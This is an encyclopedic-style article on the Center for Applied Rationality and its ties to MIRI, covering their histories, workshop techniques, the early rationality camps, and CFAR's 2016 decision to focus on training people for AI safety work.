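# The Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and the recruiting of AI alignment researchers

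## CFAR, MIRI and the idea that linked them

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small charity in Berkeley, California, that teaches adults techniques for clearer thinking, mostly at residential workshops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also a Berkeley charity, does research and public outreach meant to prevent AI systems that are more capable than people from causing human extinction. CFAR grew out of MIRI in 2012, and until 2020 its workshops also helped find and prepare researchers for MIRI. This arrangement was based on the belief that poor thinking was the main problem in the study of AI risk, and that a few days of training could help.

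### The two organisations

MIRI is the older of the two. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013.

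Work on making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend is now called alignment research. MIRI's alignment research was mathematical for a long time. Researchers in this branch, called agent foundations, try to define precisely what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. One of their questions is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute. The EA Forum's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems", in the hope of making such systems safer and more reliable.

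The terms "existential risk" and "effective altruism" also recur in what CFAR and MIRI have written about each other. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members regard existential risk as the most urgent cause, and many of CFAR's guests came from the movement.

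Neither organisation was ever large. MIRI (2025) puts its yearly spending between 2019 and 2024 at 5.4 to 7.7 million dollars, with the peak in 2020, when its team was largest. MIRI (2017) planned to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, which it regarded as a marked change from its earlier goals for team size. The field was small too. CFAR (2019) counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, two university institutes and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. A workshop programme that brought in even two or three good researchers a year would therefore have made a noticeable difference.

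MIRI's leaders have since lost confidence that technical research will succeed in time. From about 2022 they moved most of the institute's effort into warning the public and advising governments, though it still supports a little alignment research in-house. MIRI spent about 7.1 million dollars in 2025. Early in 2026 it received 10 million dollars from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and 2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that these gifts and a year-end fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves.

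CFAR (2025) reports about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. Anna Salamon, a co-founder who had worked at MIRI since 2008, led the return of the workshops in 2025. She estimates that about 1,900 people have attended a programme of four and a half days or longer. The charity's website gives a figure of 1,317 workshop alumni, apparently using a narrower definition. Full-time employees did most of the teaching in the earlier period. There cannot have been many of them at any one time, because only thirteen long-term employees had left by the end of 2019. All the instructors now work very part-time.

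### A mainline workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts four and a half days. Guests arrive on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. Most stay in one large house, usually in shared rooms, and they eat together. In a December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that a workshop usually has about 25 guests and a dozen or so staff and volunteers. For classes, the staff generally divide the guests into three groups and reshuffle them often so that everyone gets to work with everyone else.

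From 2012 to 2020, a place at a CFAR workshop cost $3,900. CFAR now charges on a sliding scale, from $1,900 for people who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year to $4,900 for those who earn more than $175,000. The fee covers food, lodging, a printed handbook and four follow-up coaching calls, and CFAR offers refunds to dissatisfied participants. Applicants first talk to a staff member, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, so that both can judge whether the workshop is a good fit. The median age of participants is 25, though the oldest have been in their seventies. CFAR particularly recommends the workshop to students and people choosing or changing careers.

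CFAR's *Sample Schedule* describes a day at the current workshops, where Salamon estimates that about two thirds of the content is classic material and one third is new. On the opening evening, guests write "bugs lists" of things they would like to fix in their lives, which they use for practice in later classes. The first full day starts with breakfast at eight. Three morning classes cover gut-level prediction, habits, and "goal factoring", in which a person breaks down something they do to see which purposes it actually serves. After a long lunch, the guests learn to use the record of similar projects to forecast how a project will go. They then have a lesson on testing several hypotheses, which includes a walk on a nearby beach, and before dinner they help each other in pairs with their problems. In the evening they work on their own projects or take apart broken objects and try to repair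 them. The programme ends at about nine or half past, and many people stay up talking.

A session late on the third day mattered more than most for recruiting. It is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask his colleagues at Bell Laboratories what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. The exercise does not favour any particular problem, but Salamon has written that in the years before 2020 she was frightened about AI risk all the time and came to the workshops partly to make progress on it. A mathematically gifted guest who had just been wondering what to do with the next ten years could therefore hear about alignment from the people there.

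### Three techniques

CFAR uses "applied rationality" to mean techniques that help a person form true beliefs and act on them. It tries to teach people when to rely on quick, automatic judgement and when to rely on slow, explicit reasoning, and it rejects the popular image of the rational person as someone who ignores intuition and calculates. Salamon names trigger-action plans, the inner simulator and double crux as the concepts that CFAR did most to spread. The *Participant Handbook* (2021), which former curriculum director Duncan Sabien wrote for people who had attended a workshop, grades each technique by how confident CFAR is in it.

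A trigger-action plan ties a small action to an event that will happen anyway. Somebody who wants more exercise but always walks straight to the lift at work might adopt the plan "when I feel the metal of the door handle, I look at the stairs". The handbook recommends the handle as a trigger because it is much harder to miss than something vague like "entering the building". It recommends looking at the stairs rather than climbing them because a glance takes no willpower and still interrupts the routine. The person then rehearses the plan ten times in their head.

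Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. The handbook cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which the plans improved results by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, a typical person with a plan does better than about 74 per cent of people without one. CFAR therefore gives the technique its top grade, "established and confirmed". The meta-analysis appeared in 2006, six years before CFAR existed, so it supports the general method but does not measure how well CFAR classes teach it.

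CFAR uses the term "inner simulator" for the intuitive sense of what will happen next, which lets a person catch a falling pen without calculating its path. The technique is to use it to answer concrete questions. For example, someone who has bought food for a party of twenty-five can imagine ten people turning up, then seventy, and notice how surprised they feel each time. Their surprise gives a rough estimate of how likely each outcome is.

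CFAR has built a longer procedure on this for plans. You imagine that several months have passed and the plan has failed. If the failure does not surprise you, you ask what went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and repeat the exercise until failure would shock you. Asking people to be pessimistic does not seem to be enough. In an experiment described in the handbook, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. The grade here is "firm" because the underlying psychology is well researched, although, according to the handbook, no formal research supports the full procedure.

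Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about another belief if it turned out to be false. In *Double Crux*, the handbook's chapter on the method, Sabien describes two people who disagree about a statement A. Their goal is to find a statement B about which they also disagree, and which could change either person's mind about A. For example, A might be "schools should have uniforms" and B might be "uniforms prevent bullying". If both people would support uniforms on learning that they prevent bullying, and oppose them on learning that they do not, the two can stop arguing about uniforms in general and look for evidence about bullying. The method counts as a success once both accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts.

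CFAR grades double crux "preliminary/tentative", the lowest of its five levels, and says it has not been formally studied. A reader who commented on the online chapter had watched people with no medical knowledge use the method on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched each other's beliefs for cruxes when they should have opened a textbook. CFAR is most confident about a technique for everyday habits, although double crux comes closest to what researchers do when they disagree.

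### The premise, in four claims

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this, according to a passage quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Five years later, in December 2016, CFAR stated the idea more broadly. Work on AI safety, it argued, was held back more by "our collective epistemology", that is, by how well the people involved form beliefs together, than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. Spelled out, the case for training alignment researchers at workshops consists of four claims:

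1. Adults can learn to think better within days.
2. What they learn carries over to hard research.
3. Alignment needs this skill more than most fields do, because it gives researchers little feedback on their errors.
4. Training adds something beyond selecting able people and introducing them to each other.

The claim about learning within days is more demanding for some kinds of learning than for others. In Salamon's experience, guests spend the first two days settling in, which leaves two and a half for the most serious conversations. The handbook describes the workshop more as a place to reflect, compare notes and try things out than as a course for mastering set techniques. The workshop could give someone a new habit or a lasting readiness to question their own plans, though the second is much harder to measure.

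Learning these techniques may not change how a person does research. Somebody can use trigger-action plans every day and do mathematics exactly as before. The handbook itself notes that the inner simulator works best in routine and social matters and where a person has plenty of experience, but nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than humans.

The argument applies especially to MIRI because of the claim about feedback. A programmer can learn of a mistake when the program crashes, and a chemist when the reaction fails. In agent foundations, a mathematician can check whether a proof is correct, but it is harder to check whether the theorem is relevant to the danger it is supposed to reduce, since the systems in question did not exist when MIRI did most of this work. Researchers could follow a mistaken approach for years without anything going visibly wrong, so, according to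 the argument, they need unusually good judgement. But the same lack of feedback makes it hard to tell whether a workshop has made their errors rarer.

The workshops could have benefited MIRI by bringing it good researchers even if the classes improved nobody's reasoning. People who pay thousands of dollars to spend five days discussing how to think differ from other people before the first lesson, which is a selection effect. There was further selection at the workshops, where Salamon recalls giving most attention to guests who might do good work on AI safety, meaning those with mathematical or computing ability and a way of thinking like MIRI's. Guests also made friends and met possible colleagues. Not every supporter of the workshops needed the full argument for them, either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave CFAR a renewal grant of a million dollars over two years, was interested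 in them mainly because it believed they drew people towards effective altruism.

The evidence gathered since then applies to the four claims separately. Surveys of guests a year after a workshop provide evidence about what adults can learn in a few days, but very little about research. Without a comparison group, a count of former guests who now work on alignment cannot separate the effect of the classes from the effect of who came and whom they met there.

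## From the Singularity Institute to a separate charity, 2008 to 2016

The Singularity Institute began teaching people to think because Yudkowsky could not get enough of them to take AI seriously. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that became the core reading of Less Wrong, a discussion website that the institute helped to run. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) he explained that the case for his institute took more clear thinking than usual to follow, so after "years of bogging down" in his work on AI he had turned to producing rationalists, meaning people who practise such thinking deliberately.

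He argued that other unpopular causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, had the same difficulty. He said they would all gain supporters if each taught general reasoning and accepted that some of its students would end up working for another cause. Everyone would have to be able to "temporarily shut up" about their own cause, however important they thought it was. CFAR's early policy of cause neutrality, which meant teaching people to think well without favouring any particular problem, was based on much the same bargain.

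### Yudkowsky's rules for a school

Yudkowsky doubted that anybody becomes very good at reasoning by pursuing it for its own sake. In *Something to Protect*, published on 30 January 2008, he asks the reader to choose between saving 400 people for certain and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many readers find it irresponsible. He then asks the reader to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500, without knowing which. Her chance of survival is 80 per cent with the safe option and 90 per cent with the gamble, which makes the arithmetic seem worth doing. Yudkowsky wrote that he "only began to grow further as a rationalist" when he had something terribly important to do.

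He did not name that something in the essay. When a reader complained, he answered that naming it would have turned a piece about rationality into propaganda, and a year later he confirmed that he had left it out on purpose. His advice would be awkward for any future school to follow, because students would need a cause to become really good, while their teachers were supposed to keep quiet about their own.

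On 15 March 2009 Yudkowsky asked how a school could know whether it was any good. *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* uses psychotherapy as a warning, relying on a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Patients in therapy got better faster than people who did nothing, but the rival schools of therapy all did about equally well, therapists did not improve with years of practice, and talking to a randomly chosen professor helped just as much. New schools kept appearing anyway, because a founder could win prestige by attracting followers and telling a good story. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Dawes was writing in the 1980s and that cognitive behavioural therapy might have better evidence. He concluded that anyone setting up an organised practice needs serious testing, and "that means a control group, an experimental group, and statistics".

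Until such tests existed, Yudkowsky wanted a safeguard against teachers who were good at nothing except teaching. In *Mandatory Secret Identities*, published on 8 April 2009, he proposed that students respect a rationality teacher no more than the smaller of two amounts, the respect the teacher earned by teaching rationality and the respect they would deserve for everything else they had done. Under this rule, an excellent teacher with an unremarkable career gets little credit, and so does a great physicist who teaches badly. Yudkowsky worried that the best students would dream only of opening their own schools, as he suspected happens in martial arts. He wrote that people should teach rationality on Sundays, or full-time after they retire.

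Readers objected at once. One imagined two teachers in the same city, John, a world-famous physicist, and Mary, who had only ever taught. If Mary's students had better careers and beat John's in every contest, the reader argued, it would be irrational to study with John. Yudkowsky replied that the rule could be dropped if there were real outside measures such as these, though he still expected teachers with other careers to do better. He had meant the rule as a substitute for evidence that nobody had yet.

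Later, another reader asked whether CFAR's instructors met the rule. Someone replied in the thread that it was not a formal requirement, though some staff had impressive careers behind them and at least one had kept up an outside career while working full-time for CFAR. Yudkowsky had advised against full-time instructors, but they did most of CFAR's teaching up to 2020.

The essay also prompted a mathematics teacher to describe a plan for Saturday sessions near San Francisco for teenagers with exceptional mathematical ability. The teacher hoped some of them would go on to do the careful science that humanity needed. The teacher admitted that the art of rationality was so far "mostly a network of plausible guesswork" and wanted the group to find out by experiment which parts worked.

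### The camps of 2011

The institute already had a programme for visiting fellows, some of whom worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose. In February 2011 it told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its next programme would be a "Rationality Bootcamp" from early June to mid-August. The boot camp had room for only ten people. The rental of its premises included a free week at the beginning, which the institute used for a shorter course that more people could attend.

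Salamon announced the course in April as the *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). It ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, with Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani as instructors. The institute paid for teaching, food and shared rooms. There were 112 applicants for just over 20 places. Salamon told newcomers they could follow the classes if they had read at least twenty of the main essays in the Sequences.

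The timetable had sixteen three-hour sessions. Eight dealt with rationality, including quick numerical estimates and Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Five covered "social effectiveness", which meant body language, courage in social situations and fashion, with trips to clothing shops. The last three covered existential risk, the institute's own concern, which took up 9 of the 48 class hours.

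Salamon wrote openly that the institute was paying for the camp because it needed more rational and effective people who could train to do research, fund it, or use their influence in other ways. One of the institute's donors asked in the comments how the graduates would reduce existential risk. Another reader thought that people who had benefited would at least be far more likely to give money for the rest of their lives, and a third was uneasy about running a course for that purpose. A young applicant asked for help describing the camp to parents "without it sounding like a cult". The suggestion that seems to have worked was to call it an internship at an AI research institution.

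The boot camp followed in June. John Faben, a participant, began a blog with *The first four days* (2011), which he wrote on a Sunday about classes held from Wednesday to Friday. He warned readers that he had probably already edited his memories to fit the story in his head. Much of the evidence about these early courses comes from accounts that participants wrote soon afterwards, and few of those participants were as careful as Faben.

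### Why a separate charity

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, proposes to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI, its name for AI with stable and beneficial goals. The institute still wanted to benefit from the training. In the same plan, it describes the rationality community as a critical source of funding and talent, and wants more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

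Readers of Less Wrong gave further reasons for a separation when they discussed the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). One said that the institute's donors expected it to spend their money on AI. The same reader thought that many sceptics and atheists saw the singularity as a fringe belief, and that linking it to careful reasoning would hurt the reputation of reasoning more than it helped the belief. Another speculated that training might grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city and overwhelm the institute's other work. The institute replied that its people generally agreed on a separation and were still working out how to do it. Elsewhere on the site, a reader noted that a separate charity could also take donations from people who cared about rationality but not about AI.

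The teachers could accept all of these practical arguments about focus and image and still care about AI. Soon after CFAR got its name, Yudkowsky wrote that it "really really needs to succeed" for the institute to be viable in the long term. He knew of no good way to find more money or core researchers without rationalists, and said his backup plans tended to look like founding CFAR again. Asked whether money or researchers mattered more, he replied that he had tried less hard to find researchers than to find funding. He suspected that with enough money he could simply identify the right people and talk to them.

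So the early case for teaching rationality had at least as much to do with donors as with alignment researchers. The institute's year-end appeal, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), supports this reading. After twelve years spent largely on building a movement, the institute declared that part of its mission accomplished, or accomplished well enough. It told donors that many qualified researchers were now available, "if we can afford to hire them".

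### The founding, and whom to teach

According to the Timelines chronology, the new charity's articles of incorporation date from 18 July 2011, when the boot camp was still going on, and the tax authorities approved it eight days later. Its legal name was then the Feynman Foundation, but people who worked on the project called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when the institute announced the name Center for Applied Rationality. The corporation adopted that name on 10 July 2012. Readers had helped to find it, and the institute thanked them in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* while asking for similar help with its own name.

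EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists four founders: Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over. Yudkowsky is not listed, but Salamon wrote for CFAR in December 2025 that she had worked on the charity "initially at Eliezer's suggestion". She said its purpose was to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated from those around them. When she joined the field in 2008, she estimated that it had the equivalent of about five full-time workers, and by her account most people she met could not take in the field's concerns.

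The first ambitions were much wider than that. Salamon has recalled that the group thought of making millions of people, or at least hundreds of thousands, more rational through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky spent time on a lesson about the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something just because you have already invested in it. He wanted somebody who barely understood the subject to be able to teach the skill to a local group by reading the lesson aloud. The founders also imagined winning over the sort of donor who gives to art museums.

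By the time of the 2012 camps, Salamon says, the plan had mostly become to teach people who were unusually easy to teach because they were willing and able to pay, practise and care. She preferred this partly because the group knew how to run a good camp, while she had few good ideas for reaching the public. She also thought that if the students paid, the teachers would answer to them rather than to a patron with an agenda. She now finds this second reason ironic, because CFAR went on to help MIRI and rely largely on donations from people worried about AI, while some of its guests were hobbyists who had not come for MIRI or AI.

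CFAR still made some effort to reach the wider public. It helped with a class at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave preference and more financial aid to applicants who seemed likely to teach others. While working at CFAR, Galef started writing *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book on reasoning that probably reached more people than the workshops did.

One early programme was deliberately selective. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute said that with another $500,000 in donations it would run a two-week summer course for teenagers who did well in mathematics and computing olympiads. It wrote that the course "may even discover motivated talent that could join our research team". In August 2012 the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp on mathematics and rationality for high-school students, opened at Berkeley. MIRI listed it among CFAR's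 first workshops and described it as for "young math geniuses".

### The camps of 2012

The adult courses resumed in the spring. Salamon's announcement, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), offers two long weekends, in May and June, for $650 each, and eight days in July for $1,500. The four founders of CFAR taught the courses with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who by then led the institute. The institute rented the houses and retreat centres.

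The fees did not cover the costs. Food and lodging for a four-night weekend came to about $115 per person per night, which left $190 from each guest, or about $4,600 from two dozen guests. Some five people, mostly paid $3,000 a month, spent more than a month preparing each camp, which cost roughly $15,000 in salaries. Salamon told applicants that the prices were too low to keep the camps going in the long run and would probably rise.

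To show that people would be glad they came, she published the results of an anonymous exit survey from the 2011 minicamp. On a scale from zero to ten, the median answer was 10 for whether participants were glad they had come, 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently, and 7 for whether their "epistemic rationality", or ability to form true beliefs, had improved. Participants rated each other's company at 9.

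These figures fall far short of the test Yudkowsky had asked for three years earlier. Nobody measured the participants' reasoning, there was no comparison group, and the participants answered as the camp was ending. A reader pointed out that people judge such things badly just after the event, when they want to justify the effort and do not want to seem disloyal to their new friends. Others thought the advertisement resembled one for a self-help seminar. Salamon accepted that the testimonials might have misled people. She said she had only meant that people much like the readers had enjoyed the camp, and that anybody who wanted proof of a changed life should wait for a later year. When another reader asked to see negative comments, she posted the participants' complaints.

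Almost a year after the 2011 camp, a participant who worked at the games company Valve reported that he dressed better, felt more relaxed among strangers and noticed more often when he was rationalising. He had also decided to want children, as his wife did, and was trying to change his feelings by spending more time enjoying children's company. His account is sincere and describes large changes in his life, but they had very little to do with research.

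### Separate in law, shared in practice

The separation was still recent in December 2012. In an appeal that month, MIRI called CFAR "now-separate" but counted launching it among its own achievements of the year, along with CFAR's five workshops and a smartphone game about judging how sure you are. The three minicamps, SPARC and a course for entrepreneurs make five, so the total apparently includes the camps that the institute had advertised and housed. Salamon has said that the 2012 minicamps still legally belonged to MIRI, even though the Feynman Foundation had existed for most of a year by then.

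People moved easily between CFAR and the institute. Salamon had come to CFAR from the institute's staff. Yudkowsky taught at the camps and posted requests on Less Wrong for exercises that CFAR could use, for which CFAR paid prizes. Michael Blume was one of eight donors who put up $115,000 to match gifts to MIRI that winter, and by 2022 he sat on CFAR's board. In 2015 CFAR started running the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which it designed to bring people towards MIRI's research. CFAR now acknowledges that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk.

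Meanwhile, AI disappeared from the official timetable. In 2011, three sessions had covered it alongside other existential risks. The 2012 advertisement listed only optional private conversations about AI, though Salamon remembers a class or two on AI safety at those camps. After that, she says, CFAR dropped it from the standard programme. An early statement of aims that she wrote describes a community with competence, accurate beliefs and "do-gooding", which she defined, without mentioning AI, as wanting to make the world better for all its people.

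A visitor could therefore reasonably take CFAR for a neutral school, and its classes were largely neutral. One minicamp participant had suspected the institute of being a little like a religion but left reassured. Nobody had pressed the guests for money or pushed AI on them, and the participant thought the organisers had put almost too little emphasis on existential risk.

Salamon, however, has written that AI risk remained a substantial reason for her work, though she does not think Galef and some of the others shared it. It affected whom she admitted and made her want to keep control of the organisation. It also made her want Bayes' theorem in the curriculum, because she believed people needed it to follow the argument about AI. A reader disputed this last point, having been convinced by a short story about postage stamps without knowing any Bayesian theory. Guests could not see any of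 this from the timetable, and admissions could serve MIRI even if classes never mentioned AI.

Salamon has since said that CFAR's openness about the mixture varied from year to year. She thinks it should have chosen a better name and written clearer fundraising appeals. People had responded with money and praise when CFAR sounded as if it would do everything, and she did not correct that impression. Some of the staff and most of the lessons really were neutral, so it is hard to call the public description false, but it left out something that a guest or donor with no interest in AI would have wanted to know. In December 2016 CFAR publicly made AI safety its focus.

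### The Future of Life Institute

CFAR grew quickly in the meantime. Timelines lists seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. The first European workshops were held in Britain in November 2014. As the number of alumni rose, some started their own projects. The best known is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity founded in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, including AI. In her 2025 account for CFAR, Salamon describes people who came to a workshop, got "pulled into some sort of magic near our classes" and in some cases went on to work at MIRI or co-found FLI.

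In July 2015, in its first round of AI safety grants, FLI awarded CFAR $111,757 for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", or almost $2,500 per student. CFAR alumni had helped to found FLI little more than a year earlier.

In January 2017, just after its change of focus, CFAR published case studies of its effect on existential risk, covering FLI, MIRI and an online discussion platform named Arbital. If the workshops did help to create FLI, that may have mattered more than recruiting many individuals, since a grantmaker can support dozens of researchers. But the selection effect is a problem here too, since people who found such a charity are likely to have cared about its subject already. Salamon herself placed the magic "near" the classes, which fits the friendships and late-night conversations at least as well as the lessons.

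## The December 2016 decision to focus on AI safety

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced on Less Wrong that CFAR had a new mission. The staff had spent several months working toward "a simple clear mission and an organization that actually works". She compared this to Luke Muehlhauser's time running the Singularity Institute, when, in her view, a simple structure replaced chaos. The new mission statement was on CFAR's website within about a week, and on 12 December Salamon published a second post to answer people who disliked the change.

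### The argument

Salamon wrote that the staff wanted an "existential win", meaning that humanity creates a stable and positive future. According to CFAR, their thinking roughly followed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they believed that general AI, if anybody ever invents it, will be "an enormously big deal". CFAR cared about AI safety in particular, and argued that progress there was limited more by how well the people involved reasoned together than by how many people endorsed the cause. It concluded that it should try to improve the thinking of the fairly small number of people tackling existential risk, both individually and as a group.

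The middle step relies on the difference between holding an opinion and knowing the reasons for it. By late 2016 the opinion that AI might be dangerous was spreading without CFAR's help. As examples, Salamon mentioned *The Economist*, *Newsweek*, President Obama and an open letter from eight thousand people. But someone who picked up this opinion from a magazine cannot tell which research would reduce the danger, or notice when new evidence ought to change the plan. If so, one more careful thinker may be worth more than many supporters. It does not follow that CFAR could produce careful thinkers by bringing people together in a shared house for a few days.

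Salamon joked that the staff had looked for an ultra-competent group who already had the problem covered behind the scenes, and had found none. They had found three groups worth working with:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better
- students and others connected with effective altruism who were deciding what to do with their careers
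- "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works when it works, even in a subject as confusing as AI safety

In the second post she explained how CFAR would choose among possible students. It would "backchain", or reason backwards from the goal to the first step. The staff would ask who was likely to do more for AI safety with better reasoning skills, and which of those people could train with CFAR. The workshops were not limited to future researchers. A reader who asked whether to send people who would work in policy or management and never do research at MIRI was told that CFAR would love to help them train.

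### Whether AI experts needed the training

In the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, one reader doubted that AI experts had much to learn. The reader argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and that anyone who has mastered so hard a subject must already think fairly well. A defender of CFAR replied that they themselves knew a lot of mathematics, thanks to raw intelligence and demanding teachers, but had hardly ever considered how to learn it faster or whether it was the right thing to be curious about.

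Someone else brought up a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells about his own mistake. Kahneman helped to discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. He once led a team that was writing a textbook on judgement and decision-making, and he asked each member to estimate when they would have a finished draft. Most guessed around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert realised that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

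The story shows, as intended, that expertise in a subject does not guarantee good judgement about one's own work. It is also awkward for CFAR. Another reader asked why anybody would expect a teacher of rationality to cure the planning fallacy in others if its discoverer could not avoid it. The reply was that knowing about an error might make a person less prone to it without making them immune. That is reasonable, but it is much less than a cure. A further reader pointed out that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune teaching software companies.

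The defender also suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean that their own work was dangerous. The sceptic replied that a safety researcher might exaggerate the danger, because otherwise they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Neither story is evidence about any actual researcher. The defender's example also fits the new mission badly, because CFAR meant to work with AI researchers who already cared about safety, so those who dismissed the danger would not attend. Someone else made the more general argument that people who sign up for such training have already decided to examine their own thinking, while those who need it most will stay away unless attending brings them status.

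### What would continue

One reader feared that CFAR would drop its public workshops and hoped that someone else would take them over. Salamon answered that CFAR would continue them "at least for now", with less direct focus but probably about as much development time as before. The staff valued an independent rationality community, because varied people doing varied things improved the art of rationality and kept it honest. CFAR also still relied on workshop fees for part of its operating budget.

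A guest with no interest in AI could be glad that CFAR wanted independent minds around, but might be less pleased to learn that their fee supported an organisation whose main effort was meant for others. A large enough donation could also have removed the financial reason for welcoming such guests.

Salamon said CFAR was also working on a course for instructors and was glad to help other people run their own training. Galef was about to start a small offshoot called Convergence, which would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia. Convergence would begin under CFAR's auspices but would take no position on AI.

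### "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting"

Salamon gave the approach a slogan, "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score is a standard measure of the accuracy of predictions, and signal-boosting means spreading a message to more people. Salamon explained to a reader that she thought it better to improve the accuracy of people's predictions than to promote any particular view.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, a forecast of 0.5 scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and a forecast of 0.4 scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. People get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If you think the chance of rain is 0.7 and say so, your expected score is 0.21, whereas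 exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

A reader named Jonah pointed out that "Brier-boosting" sounds like making predictions worse, since a lower Brier score is better. Someone else was not worried, because programmers talk of boosting a bug from priority 3 to priority 1 and nobody misunderstands them.

Jonah's more serious complaint was about small probabilities. He compared four people who had given different forecasts for an event that then happened. The table also shows their penalties under the logarithmic rule, which he preferred. Under this rule, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so lower is again better.

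| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.82 |

The Brier score differs by 0.11 between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but by only about 0.02 between one in a hundred and one in a million. Most people would say that the first drop was slightly worse and the second far worse, which fits the logarithmic rule, where the gaps are 0.22 and 9.21.

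The Brier score also depends on how a person words a prediction. Jonah imagined a basketball player who takes three free throws and makes them all. One observer gave each throw a probability of 0.9 and got a total score of 3 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.03. Another agreed with that estimate but made a single prediction that all three would go in, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and got (1 − 0.729)², or about 0.073. Their scores differed even though they believed the same thing. With a logarithmic score, both would have a penalty of 0.32.

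Salamon thanked Jonah for the explanation and told another reader that the name was "just a pun". The designer of the Credence Game, a game about judging how sure you are, had used logarithmic scoring for similar reasons and disliked seeing CFAR name its strategy for changing the world after the less natural rule. The choice of formula doesn't change the slogan's meaning, but small probabilities matter to the subject because people who disagree about AI risk may disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. Both rules also require known outcomes, so CFAR could score its students on hundreds of everyday questions, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it.

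### How much neutrality CFAR could keep

Some of the people who complained to Salamon shared her worry about AI. They thought AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay neutral, because an explicit focus would put off some of the many kinds of people the cause needed. Salamon replied mainly to them in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), where she separated the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR could keep from those it could not.

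CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it was misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion and let students develop their own values and arguments, whichever side that led them to. It would do nothing to students that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This last promise is the most demanding, because it would rule out actions such as seating a gifted mathematician next to a MIRI researcher at dinner and passing it off as chance, if the plan depended on the mathematician not knowing.

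One reader did not understand the promise about information, so another explained it with an example in which a libertarian named Bob asks Alice, a social democrat, about a government policy. Alice might be tempted to tell Bob only what supports her own position. She could instead tell him everything relevant that she knows, or everything that someone with his starting beliefs would find credible. The second reader said CFAR was promising to do one of the last two, and CFAR replied that it would "seriously attempt this, at least".

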